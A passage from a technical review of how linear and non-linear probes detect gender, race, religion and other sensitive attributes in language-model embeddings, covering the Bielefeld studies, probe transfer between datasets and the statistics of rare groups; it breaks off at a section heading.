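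Dilution by unmarked texts therefore can't explain a low AUROC for a rare group in such a dataset. The labels may be wrong, the probe may have had too few positive examples to learn from, or the model may not encode the group in a way the probe can read.

Rarity still makes the result less certain. With 1,000 held-out comments, 20 of them positive, $\sigma_0$ is 0.065 and an AUROC has to reach about 0.61 to count as a detection. A good probe will easily pass that. If the unmarked texts had random labels, a probe on 1,000 texts with 20 markers couldn't be expected to exceed 0.52. To detect a mediocre AUROC of 0.6 with 80% power at 2% prevalence, an auditor would need about 2,600 comments, including 53 positives.

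Hai and Li's formula is more relevant where labels describe authors, as in TwitterAAE, because a text may then contain no clue to its label. For example, people talking to a chatbot have a gender whether or not they reveal it. If only one conversation in ten gave any clue to the person's gender, and women and men were equally common, no probe could exceed an AUROC of about 0.6, so a score of 0.58 would be close to the best possible.

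Texts without an explicit marker may still contain other clues. Hai and Li trained a gender probe only on sentences with words such as "man" and "woman", then applied it to unmarked sentences about 16 stereotyped professions. It separated the male-dominated professions from the female-dominated ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. When they labelled these unmarked sentences to match the stereotype more often than chance, the AUROC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as the markers became rare, instead of falling to 0.5. In real data, occupation and gender are correlated, so an author's gender may be easier to predict than a count of explicit markers suggests, but the probe will partly be detecting occupation.

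## How the methods compare across datasets, groups and models

Two studies from Bielefeld University tested these methods directly on sensitive attributes. Schröder and colleagues (2025) compared CAVs, CBMs and bias subspaces on four datasets. Schröder and colleagues (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes on eight datasets.

### Three methods on four datasets

The 2025 study used BIOS for gender, TwitterAAE for race (using dialect as a proxy), and Jigsaw and CrowS-Pairs for gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. Texts in BIOS and TwitterAAE each have one of two labels, while those in Jigsaw and CrowS-Pairs can have several.

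The researchers took embeddings from three kinds of pretrained model: encoders, which read a text in both directions; decoders, which read from left to right; and an OpenAI embedding model. They didn't fine-tune any of them. For the encoders and decoders, they tried both mean pooling and a single classification token.

The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over attributes, for CAVs and CBMs on held-out texts from the training dataset and on texts from other datasets.

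| Tested on | CAV, same dataset | CAV, transferred | CBM, same dataset | CBM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Jigsaw | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | not reported | 0.37 | not reported | 0.45 |
| TwitterAAE | not reported | 0.08 | not reported | 0.005 |

Both methods identify gender almost perfectly when trained and tested on BIOS, and both fail on BIOS when trained on other datasets. But their scores in the second case aren't directly comparable. A CBM needs task labels, which only BIOS and Jigsaw have, so those CBMs must have been trained on Jigsaw, while the CAVs could also have been trained on CrowS-Pairs.

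The Jigsaw row has a similar problem. The CBM score of 0.43 averages over several attributes, while the transfer score of 0.22 covers only gender, because BIOS is the only other dataset that could train a CBM and gender is its only attribute. If the comments resemble Jigsaw's full labelled set, flagging every one would give an F1 of about 0.20 for gender, so these CBMs transferred hardly anything useful at their chosen cut-off.

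The CrowS-Pairs scores look better partly because every sentence in that dataset mentions some group, which raises the F1 score achievable by guessing. Measuring how much the methods' performance dropped in transfer would require a same-dataset score.

### A wrong direction or a wrong cut-off

A transferred probe can fail because its direction doesn't track the attribute in the new texts, or because the direction works but the cut-off is in the wrong place. The CBM score of 0.11 on BIOS suggests that the cut-off was at least part of the problem. F1 depends only on precision and recall, and solving its formula for recall gives

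$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1 \cdot \text{precision}}{2 \cdot \text{precision} - F_1}$$

An F1 of 0.11 implies a recall of about 6%, whether precision is 50% or 100%. So the CBMs flagged very few biographies, although every biography in BIOS is labelled either female or male. This is a rough estimate because 0.11 is an average over models and groups.

Probes for other concepts can also transfer poorly, and research on them provides examples of both failures. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful prompts and concluded that their cut-offs need recalibrating on each new dataset. That is easy to fix, but the other failure is more serious. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on one set of questions to detect whether a model's answer was correct. On a second dataset, HaluEval, their AUROC was 0.18 to 0.47, which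 is worse than guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present, but it lay along a direction almost at right angles to the first (cosine 0.08). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truthfulness probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were fairly well aligned.

AUROC on the new dataset would distinguish the two failures because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The correlations in the 2025 study don't depend on one either, but Schröder and colleagues pooled the transferred and same-dataset results when plotting them.

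If probes transfer poorly because of the direction they learn, training on several datasets may help. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the AUROC of Mistral-7B's probes by 42 points on one dataset and 33 on another. The gains for GPT-2 models were at most about 5 points. Neither Bielefeld study appears to have used combined training for sensitive attributes, though Jigsaw, CrowS-Pairs and BIOS all have gender labels.

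### Why the TwitterAAE score is so low

The F1 of 0.08 on TwitterAAE is a special case because the label meant different things in training and testing. The CAVs learned race from texts in Jigsaw and CrowS-Pairs that mention it, but were tested on whether a tweet was in African-American English. People rarely name their own race when they write casually, so even a perfect detector of racial mentions would flag almost none of these tweets and would also have an F1 close to zero.

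Schröder and colleagues give the same explanation. The 2026 study supports it, because dialect was easy to read from the embeddings of several models when probes were trained on the tweets themselves with dialect labels. The linear probe reached a PR-AUC between 0.91 and 0.94 in four of the six model families with TwitterAAE results.

The failure counts against the study's aim of finding concepts that respond to both mentions and style. A direction trained on mentions evidently doesn't respond to dialect, so detecting both probably requires two directions.

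### Attributes, models and pooling

Across all datasets and models, correlations between concept scores and labels were higher for gender and religion than for race and disability. CAVs and CBMs did slightly better overall than bias subspaces, though bias subspaces did equally well in some cases.

The ranking of attributes partly reflects which datasets contributed to each. The gender results include BIOS, where pronouns reveal the person's gender, and the race results include TwitterAAE, which measures a different concept. When Schröder and colleagues split the gender results by dataset, BIOS was much easier than Jigsaw or CrowS-Pairs. Comparing religion with disability is fairer, since the results for both come only from Jigsaw and CrowS-Pairs. The methods still did worse on disability, but it is also a rarer and more varied category in CrowS-Pairs.

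Some independent evidence suggests that race is harder. Robbani compared Mistral-7B's representations of groups with opinion surveys and found a weaker match for every pair of attributes that included race. The match also depended on the wording of the prompt. For race combined with religion, the best-matching part of the model had a correlation with the surveys of 0.16 under one prompt template and 0.45 under another. This evidence is indirect because the comparison tests how the model arranges groups, not whether a probe can detect them.

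OpenAI's embedding model had the highest correlations, followed by the encoders and then the decoders. Schröder and colleagues attribute the embedding model's lead to its vectors, which have 1.5 to 2 times as many dimensions as those of the other models. That is plausible, but the model was also trained differently, to produce useful embeddings of whole texts.

Mean pooling worked better than the classification token. Using that token may also explain why the decoders did worse than the encoders, since decoders never learn to use it as a summary. The 2026 study used only mean pooling, and in it the decoders no longer did worse. On CrowS-Pairs, the linear probe's PR-AUC was 0.54 to 0.57 for the Llama, OPT and Pythia families, compared with 0.49 for BERT and 0.55 for RoBERTa. On Jigsaw, it was 0.46 to 0.50 for the decoders, 0.46 for BERT and 0.40 for RoBERTa.

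### Frequent groups and marginalized groups

Schröder and colleagues (2025) also report that CAVs and CBMs did best on the groups most frequent in the training data, even though training gave extra weight to positive examples. Bias subspaces did better on marginalized groups than on majority groups. They give no numbers for individual groups, so readers can't tell how large either effect was or which groups it covers.

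The two findings aren't direct opposites, partly because "frequent" and "majority" mean different things. In Jigsaw, more comments mention women than men, so a method that favours frequent groups should do slightly better on women.

For gender, the advantage for marginalized groups can't have come from BIOS. With two groups, the bias-subspace scores are exact opposites, and in BIOS so are the labels, since every biography is either female or male. If $s_f$ and $s_m$ are the two scores and $y_f$ and $y_m$ the two labels, then

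$$\text{corr}(s_f, y_f) = \text{corr}(-s_m,\, 1 - y_m) = \text{corr}(s_m, y_m)$$

so both genders must get the same correlation. Any difference for gender has to come from Jigsaw and CrowS-Pairs, where a text can mention both genders or neither.

The advantage may exist because people name marginalized groups more explicitly. A comment about a Black politician may include the word "Black", while a comment about a white politician usually doesn't mention race. Word lists suit the first kind of comment better. This is a guess, and testing it would require the results for each group.

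### Linear and non-linear probes on eight datasets

The weak results of 2025 could mean that linear methods are too simple. To test this, Schröder and colleagues (2026) trained a linear layer and a network with one hidden layer (an MLP) on the same embeddings. They used two to four models from most families, with up to 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's embedding models. They trained each probe to predict all the groups in a dataset at once and averaged its PR-AUC over four folds of cross-validation.

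The table shows the linear probe's results across the model families and the range of differences when the MLP replaced it. A positive difference means the MLP did better.

| Dataset | Lowest family | Median family | Highest family | MLP minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| WinoQueer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| TwitterAAE (six families) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.00 to +0.10 |
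| StereoSet | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.04 to +0.06 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.80 | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Jigsaw | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.02 to +0.09 |
| SBIC | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.05 to +0.02 |
| ImplicitHate | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | −0.03 to +0.01 |

The choice of dataset affects the scores far more than the choice of probe. The high scores on WinoQueer may be inflated, because its near-identical template sentences could have been in both the training and test folds. The low scores on SBIC and ImplicitHate may be better than they look, because guessing would score very low on the many rare groups in those datasets.

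The researchers compared the probes by pairing results for the same model, dataset and group. The linear probe was better overall (t = 4.977, p < 0.01), but the effect size was only d = 0.079. If $d$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as is common for paired results, there were about $(4.977/0.079)^2 \approx 4{,}000$ pairs. With so many pairs, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant. The pairs also share models and datasets, so they carry less information than 4,000 independent comparisons.

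A larger effect size can accompany a smaller gain in PR-AUC. On TwitterAAE, the MLP's advantage was d = 0.55, the largest for any dataset, yet it improved the PR-AUC by 0.01 or less in five of the six families. On CrowS-Pairs, the linear probe's advantage was only d = 0.35, but its PR-AUC was about 0.05 higher on average across the families and up to 0.15 higher, for OpenAI's embeddings. A small but consistent difference can produce a larger $d$ than a big but variable one, so the difference in PR-AUC is more useful for choosing a probe.

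The MLP also did better on Jigsaw (d = 0.47) and with all the DeBERTa models (0.28), Llama-3.2-1B (0.34), Pythia-410m (0.36) and the large XLNet (0.21). It had no consistent advantage with the other Llama, Pythia and XLNet models. The linear probe did better with BERT (0.24), RoBERTa (0.29) and OpenAI's embeddings (0.58).

Some probes produced no result because their training failed to converge, even after the researchers repeated it a few times. Success rates ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the model, and most failures were on WinoQueer, TwitterAAE and the hate-speech datasets. The average scores therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

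### Whether the non-linear advantage transfers

An MLP can beat a linear probe because it detects the attribute better or because it learns quirks of one dataset's labels. Schröder and colleagues reasoned that quirks shouldn't help on other datasets. They took models from six families in which the MLP had shown some benefit, trained both probes on each dataset except TwitterAAE, and tested them on the others.

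Even with these models, the linear probe did at least as well as the MLP on held-out texts from six of the seven training datasets, all except Jigsaw. The table shows the MLP's PR-AUC minus the linear probe's for the two training datasets with the clearest patterns.

| Tested on | Trained on Jigsaw, all models | Trained on Jigsaw, Llama-3.2-1B | Trained on SBIC, all models | Trained on SBIC, Llama-3.2-1B |
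|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | +0.116 | +0.184 | −0.059 | +0.162 |
| SBIC | +0.050 | +0.112 | −0.056 | +0.091 |
| BIOS | +0.044 | +0.013 | +0.005 | +0.228 |
| CrowS-Pairs | +0.070 | +0.143 | −0.056 | +0.099 |
| ImplicitHate | +0.039 | +0.062 | −0.144 | −0.024 |
| StereoSet | +0.052 | +0.114 | −0.089 | +0.176 |
| WinoQueer | +0.060 | +0.265 | −0.080 | +0.117 |

After training on Jigsaw, the MLP kept an advantage on every other dataset, but the advantage was on average only a third to three fifths as large as on Jigsaw. So the MLP seems to have learned something general about the groups, and perhaps something specific to Jigsaw's labels. After training on SBIC, the MLP did worse nearly everywhere. Schröder and colleagues suspect that SBIC's labels are inconsistent or follow a very specific pattern. Yet with Llama-3.2-1B the MLP did better in six of the seven tests, so the training labels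 can't be the whole explanation.

The paper reports only the differences between the probes, so these results show which one transfers better but not whether either transfers well. A gain of 0.05 means little if both probes perform close to chance.

The size of the advantage on Jigsaw is also uncertain. It was 0.116 here, but between 0.00 and 0.06 for the same families under cross-validation. The researchers used a different split for cross-validation and warn that the results can differ. They also may not have used every model in each family.

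The researchers favor training set size as the explanation for the MLP's success on Jigsaw, which has 10 to 20 times as many training texts as SBIC or ImplicitHate. Results from other fields fit this explanation. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) used probes to find misconceptions in language models' representations. With 565 training examples, the MLP did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples from another dataset, it did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained several kinds of classifier on up to 1,024 examples for each of 113 tasks, including whether a historical figure was male. Logistic regression had the best AUROC more often than any other method, including MLPs.

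For sensitive attributes, Hai and Li trained probes on 300 sentences at a time. The MLP's AUROC was more than 0.005 higher than the linear probe's in only 4 of 72 tests. The MLP detected the attribute in 53 tests and the linear probe in 69, so with small samples a non-linear probe can miss a real signal.

More data doesn't guarantee that an MLP will do much better than a linear probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), an MLP that judged the truth of medical statements improved on the linear probe's AUROC by an average of 0.023 across four styles of writing. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 comparisons.

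Jigsaw is larger, but its comments are also longer and more varied than template sentences, and its raters labelled every mention of a group. Training both probes on a random twentieth of Jigsaw would separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences. If the MLP lost its advantage, the amount of data would be the likely cause.

### Does a group's share of the data matter?

In the 2025 study, trained probes did best on frequent groups, but in 2026 Schröder and colleagues found no clear correlation between a group's share of a dataset and its PR-AUC. Scores varied widely between groups within a dataset, and some groups scored high on one dataset and much lower on another. The researchers suspect that each dataset's labelling patterns hide any effect of frequency.

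The change of metric could explain part of the disagreement. The 2025 finding is based on Pearson correlations, which fall sharply for rare groups even if the probe separates the texts equally well. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the correlation fell by more than half as the group's share dropped from 50% to 2%. PR-AUC fell less, from 0.98 to about 0.76, so other differences between groups can more easily hide the effect of a group's frequency. But the metric can't explain all of the disagreement, because PR-AUC should still favour frequent groups if everything else is equal.

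The eight datasets differ in much more than how often each group appears. WinoQueer divides its LGBTQ+ sentences among nine groups, so each group accounts for about one sentence in 18 on average, yet the PR-AUC is 1.00. SBIC's groups may have similar shares and score far lower. Even if PR-AUC rises with a group's share within each dataset, that link could disappear when the results are combined.

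A group's share of a dataset is also a poor measure of how much data a probe has to learn from. A group with 2% of Jigsaw's 450,000 labelled comments has 9,000 positive examples, while a group with 7% of CrowS-Pairs has only about 105 pairs. If the number of examples is what matters, there is no reason to expect a consistent link with share across datasets of such different sizes.

Label errors could either create or hide a link. If the error rates are the same for every group, the errors hurt rare groups more, which would make frequent groups look better. If some rare groups have an unmistakable name and some common ones don't, the errors could have the opposite effect. The studies also covered different groups. The 2025 study dropped the smallest ones, while the 2026 study covered a broader range, including the LGBTQ+ groups in WinoQueer.

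So neither the 2025 result nor the 2026 result shows whether rarity makes representations worse. A better test would compare AUROC with the number of positive examples within each dataset. Other researchers could run this test using the public code in HammerLabML's *PreSeCoLM* repository, which has one branch for each study.

### Why the scores are low

Schröder and colleagues (2026) list three possible reasons for the weak results of 2025: the models may not represent the attributes well enough, the labels may be too inconsistent, or linear methods may be too simple.

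Their own results are the strongest evidence against the idea that linear methods are too simple. Scores were lowest on SBIC and ImplicitHate, and switching to an MLP changed them by between −0.05 and +0.02. These datasets may be too small for an MLP to learn a non-linear encoding, so one could still exist. But researchers can't expect to improve low scores on such datasets just by adding a hidden layer.

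Inconsistent labelling would explain the ranking of the datasets well. With BERT embeddings, the linear probe scored 1.00 on BIOS, where pronouns determine the label, and 0.87 on StereoSet, where the label existed before the text. It scored 0.46 on Jigsaw, 0.18 on SBIC and 0.15 on ImplicitHate, where people judged the texts. But the datasets also differ in what they label. SBIC and ImplicitHate label only the targets of hostility, which are harder to recognise than mentions, and their groups are rarer. Good labels also aren't enough for a high score, since the median on CrowS-Pairs was only 0.51 even though the researchers had reviewed and adjusted its labels themselves.

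CrowS-Pairs also provides the best evidence that models differ in how well they represent these attributes. OpenAI's embeddings reached 0.80, while no other family exceeded 0.57 with the same sentences and labels. Every model faced the same label errors and the same shortage of training texts, so these can't explain the gap. The other embeddings must contain less information about the groups or contain it in a form that is harder to learn from a small dataset.

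The order reversed on TwitterAAE, where OpenAI's embeddings scored 0.50 and four other families scored above 0.90. Schröder and colleagues describe the 0.50 as random guessing and suggest that OpenAI's models lose information about dialect before the last layer. An embedding built to capture meaning might well discard style. But training failed altogether for five families on this dataset, so a problem with the training procedure could also explain OpenAI's score. Training a different classifier on the same embeddings would be an easy check.

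Other models do represent something about dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) paired 7,000 tweets from TwitterAAE with machine translations into standard English and calculated the average difference between their representations. Adding this average difference at four layers made six language models choose the African-American English continuation of a tweet in that dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. These models have 14 to 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the smaller models in the Bielefeld studies.

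The choice of layer may also explain low scores. The 2026 study read only the last layer, but Kantamneni and colleagues got their best results from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through each model. A low score at the last layer therefore doesn't rule out a good representation in an earlier layer.

When the label describes the author, the text may not contain enough information to predict it. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of two models to predict what chatbot users had reported about themselves. The best F1, averaged over categories, was around 0.40 when the probes predicted among all categories and around 0.70 when they predicted between two equally common ones, where guessing gives about 0.50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, as expected, since it affects how people write.

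A classifier that uses only the words of a text can help distinguish these explanations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends running one alongside every probe. If the word-based classifier succeeds where the probe fails, the text contains the information and the labels are good enough to learn from, so the problem lies in the embedding or the probe. If both fail, the most likely causes are the labels or the texts.

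## Groups with few labelled examples

A probe can score badly on a rare group for three reasons. With few labelled texts, the estimated direction may be far from the true one. The direction may be good but the cut-off badly placed, so that the probe flags almost nothing. Or the language model may represent the group weakly, in which case more labels will help only up to a point. Only this third reason concerns the model rather than the probe. The two Bielefeld studies report conflicting results on whether a group's frequency matters, and neither separated these causes.

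### The error in an estimated direction

Suppose a model encodes two groups equally well, but one group has 200 labelled texts and the other has 10. Each embedding has $p$ numbers. Texts with the label scatter around one average and texts without it around another, with independent bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 1 in every number. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two true averages and $s$ its length. The difference of means estimated from $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative texts is

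$$w = \delta + e, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

where $e$ is the estimation error and $v$ is its variance in each of the $p$ numbers. On new texts, the average scores of the two classes are about $w \cdot \delta \approx s^2$ apart. The scores within each class have a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$, which is about $\sqrt{s^2 + pv}$. Two bell curves whose averages lie $D$ standard deviations apart give an AUROC of $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, so

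$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2\,(s^2 + pv)}}\right)$$

The error in each number is small, but the term $pv$ adds up the errors in all of them. The table uses 768 dimensions, a separation of $s = 4$ and 1,000 negative texts.

| Positive texts | $s^2$ (signal) | $pv$ (error) | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 154 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 16 | 78 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
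| 20 | 16 | 39 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 16 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 16 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| True direction known | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

In this example, the model represents both groups equally well, so the smaller group's lower score (0.88 against 0.99) doesn't reflect a worse representation. If a group with 200 positives had scored 0.88, its separation would be about 2.3 instead of 4. Readers therefore need to know how many positives a group has to interpret its AUROC.

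*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proved that this build-up of small errors can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. The result depends on $n_1 n_2/(pn)$, where $n = n_1 + n_2$, which is $1/(pv)$ in the notation used here. The theorem assumes classes of comparable size, so it doesn't strictly cover 10 texts against 1,000. Real embeddings also vary much more in some directions than in others, so the table illustrates how the errors build up but shouldn't be used to predict a score.

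One remedy is to reduce $p$, the number of dimensions. If 200 dimensions kept all of the separation, ten positives would give an AUROC of 0.97. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) kept the top 200 principal components of 2,304 dimensions when it corrected its probes for correlated noise. Keeping only the top components is risky for a rare group, because they are the directions in which texts vary most. A group that makes up 1% of the texts adds only 0.16 to the variance along its own direction, compared with a noise variance of 1 in every direction, so the reduction may well discard that direction. Fan and Fan choose dimensions with a t-test between the classes, but the test needs labels, which are scarce here.

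### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

Imbalance can also ruin a probe's yes-or-no answers while leaving its ranking intact. Under the same assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a text with embedding $h$ mentions the group:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid h)}{P(y=0 \mid h)} = \delta \cdot h + b_0 + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence and $b_0$ is a constant that depends only on the two class averages. Logistic regression estimates an expression of this form. Prevalence affects only the intercept, the part of the expression that is the same for every text, so a change in prevalence shifts every score by the same amount and keeps the texts in the same order.

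For example, a group with a separation of 2 has an AUROC of 0.92. If half the texts mention the group, a cut-off at a probability of 50% finds 84% of those that do. If only 1% mention it, the intercept falls by 4.6 and the same cut-off finds 10%. That cut-off still makes the fewest mistakes overall, but it isn't much use for finding the group.

*On the Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (2017) proves an exact version for a simple model with yes-or-no inputs, where multiplying the counts of one class changes only the intercept. In practice, the ranking is reliable only if the other coefficients are estimated well, which still depends on the few positives. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, build on a 2007 result by Owen about a fixed number of positives and an unlimited number of negatives. In that limit,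 the fitted direction depends on the positives only through their average. With the spherical noise assumed here, the limit is the difference of means, including all the error in the average of ten texts. Changing the classifier may not help, since *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) finds the same limit for a family of linear methods.

The difference of means has a cut-off problem of its own. A common choice is the midpoint between the average scores of the two training classes, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used with 5,000 texts in each class. With unequal classes the midpoint is off by

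$$\frac{p}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

because the few positives helped to create the direction and so score much higher on it than new texts from the same group. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the midpoint is 38 units too high, while the true averages of the two classes are only 16 apart. The probe would find about one in a thousand of the group's texts, despite its AUROC of 0.88. Choosing the cut-off on texts that played no part in the fit removes this bias.

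### Twenty test texts

Even a perfectly estimated direction needs testing, and a rare group leaves few texts to test it on. If a probe finds 18 of 20 texts, its recall is 0.90. The Wilson interval gives the range of true recalls compatible with a measured recall $\hat r$ on $n$ texts:

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

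At 95% confidence ($z = 1.96$), a measured recall of 18 out of 20 gives a range of 0.70 to 0.97, and 180 out of 200 gives 0.85 to 0.93. A recall of 16 out of 20 gives 0.58 to 0.92, so it isn't clearly worse than the 0.90 of a common group.

Adding negatives to the test set hardly reduces the standard error. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.88 measured on 20 positives and 1,000 negatives has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly all of it due to having only 20 positives. For a researcher with 30 positives in total, each one held out for testing therefore makes the estimate more precise but the direction worse. Cross-validation uses every text both to find the direction and to test it, but has the wider error margins described earlier.

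### Telling the causes apart

As with transferred probes, a high AUROC with a low recall or F1 points to a misplaced cut-off.

To distinguish a badly estimated direction from a weak representation, a researcher can make a common group artificially rare. If the rare group has ten training positives, the researcher draws ten positives at random from the common group, fits a direction, tests it, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. If the rare group's AUROC falls within the range of these results, scarcity alone can explain it. If it falls well below that range, scarcity alone does not explain it, and the cause may be a weak representation in the model, label errors, or texts that mention the group less directly.

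None of the comparisons in the Bielefeld studies worked this way. The check needs no new labels.

### What helps when labels are scarce

**Class weights.** Most software for logistic regression can count each positive text as if it were $n_-/n_+$ texts. Under the assumptions above, this moves the intercept back by $\log(n_-/n_+)$, which fixes the cut-off problem. In the example with a separation of 2, recall at 1% prevalence returns to 84%, but the probe also flags 16% of the other texts, and only about one in twenty flagged texts mentions the group. The probe's scores can also no longer be read as probabilities, since a text scored at 50% has a 1% chance of mentioning the group. The weights add no information about the direction, which may be why the trained probes in the 2025 Bielefeld study still did best on frequent groups even though positives got extra weight.

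**Keeping all the negatives.** The formula for $v$ suggests that discarding negatives to balance the data is a mistake. In the running example, ten positives give an AUROC of 0.88 with 1,000 negatives, but 0.81 with only ten. The benefit is limited, because going from equal classes to unlimited negatives only halves $v$, which is the same as doubling both classes. At 100 positives, keeping 1,000 negatives instead of 100 adds only 0.01 to the AUROC.

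In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found much the same pattern in real models, though their tasks were detecting spam and dishonest answers, not identity. For spam, they trained 13 types of probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, with either 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives or as many negatives as positives. For honesty, they used layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 340 negatives. They tested every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

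| Gain from keeping all negatives | AUROC, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Spam probes tested on text messages | +0.012 | −0.011 |

These are averages for the five best probes. On text messages, the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.03 with 1–10 positive examples and by 0.06 with 50–150, so the gain doesn't seem to transfer reliably. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes in the loss for their linear probes, which worked better than sampling positive examples more often.

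No one has tested whether the gains carry over to identity. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and group labels are often noisier. Missed mentions are a minor problem, at least for the difference of means. If 1% of the texts labelled negative actually mention the group, the estimated difference gets 1% shorter but still points the same way, provided the missed texts resemble the mentions that raters caught.

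**Synthetic examples.** Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the real emails. Increasing the number 10-fold or 20-fold made results worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Probes that compare a text with each class's average declined most, while probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving.

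Generated texts can distort a difference of means. If they are variations on ten originals, the average reflects whatever is peculiar to those ten, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. The average also picks up the generator's style, and after tenfold upsampling, nine in ten positives are synthetic. For a sensitive attribute, a model asked for comments about Sikhs may also write stereotyped ones, and the direction will then partly represent the stereotype.

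Researchers can use a **word list** to locate an attribute without any labelled texts. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) built a gender direction from nine word pairs such as she–he, averaging each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. They then trained two logistic regressions on 70% of a set of 470 first names to predict whether mostly women or mostly men have each name. One used the name's whole vector, and the other used only its projection onto the gender direction.

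| Model | Accuracy with the whole vector | Accuracy with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% |

In three of the four models, a single score built from word lists did about as well as a classifier with thousands of weights, or better. Estimation error would explain this, because about 330 names are few for fitting thousands of weights but plenty for setting a cut-off on one score. This is good evidence for using word lists when labels are scarce, but it covers only women and men, who have the most extensive lists of any groups, and few of the names were ambiguous.

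Merging two rare groups doubles the number of positive examples but replaces the groups' separate directions with their average. Suppose each group has ten positives and a separation of 4. If their true directions are at right angles, merging lowers the AUROC for each group from 0.88 to 0.80. By the same formula, merging helps only if the cosine between the directions is above about 0.48, or above 0.84 if each group has 200 positives. Merging therefore makes sense mainly for very small groups that the model represents in similar ways, but that similarity is hard to check with so few examples. The merged direction also can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

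### Predicting who is using a chatbot

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to predict what chatbot users had reported about themselves. Few of the participants were non-binary, Muslim, Black or widowed, so the researchers also trained probes on two groups of equal size.

Macro F1 was higher on these balanced pairs (about 0.7) than on all groups (0.4), but choosing between two groups is easier than choosing among several, so the difference isn't evidence that balancing improved the probes. Because 0.7 is still low, imbalance was probably not the only obstacle.

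The balanced pairs also left out most of the groups that prompted the balancing. The gender pair was women and men, and the religion pair was Christians and people with no affiliation. The balanced results therefore don't cover non-binary or Muslim participants.

Keeping each participant's conversations in the same fold matters especially for a rare group. The Community Alignment Dataset has about 22 conversations per participant, so ten people might supply 220. If any two conversations by the same person have a correlation of 0.5 in the quantity being averaged, the 220 are worth

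$$\frac{220}{1 + (22 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 19$$

independent conversations. With five folds, each test would contain two people from the group.

Prompting a model directly didn't avoid the problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues prompted Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer the demographics behind 7,481 conversations. It beat a baseline of always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4, against 73.2 for this baseline. It chose white, male and 18–34 too often, and never answered that a user was 55 or older.

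Trained probes can also appear accurate by always predicting the most common label. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown" to questions about gender. With ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5-32B answered "unknown" to 99.89% of the questions in one benchmark, so a probe could agree with it almost perfectly by always predicting "unknown". The probes did agree with it almost perfectly, but their F1 was so low that Pearman and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

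### Whether models represent rare groups less well

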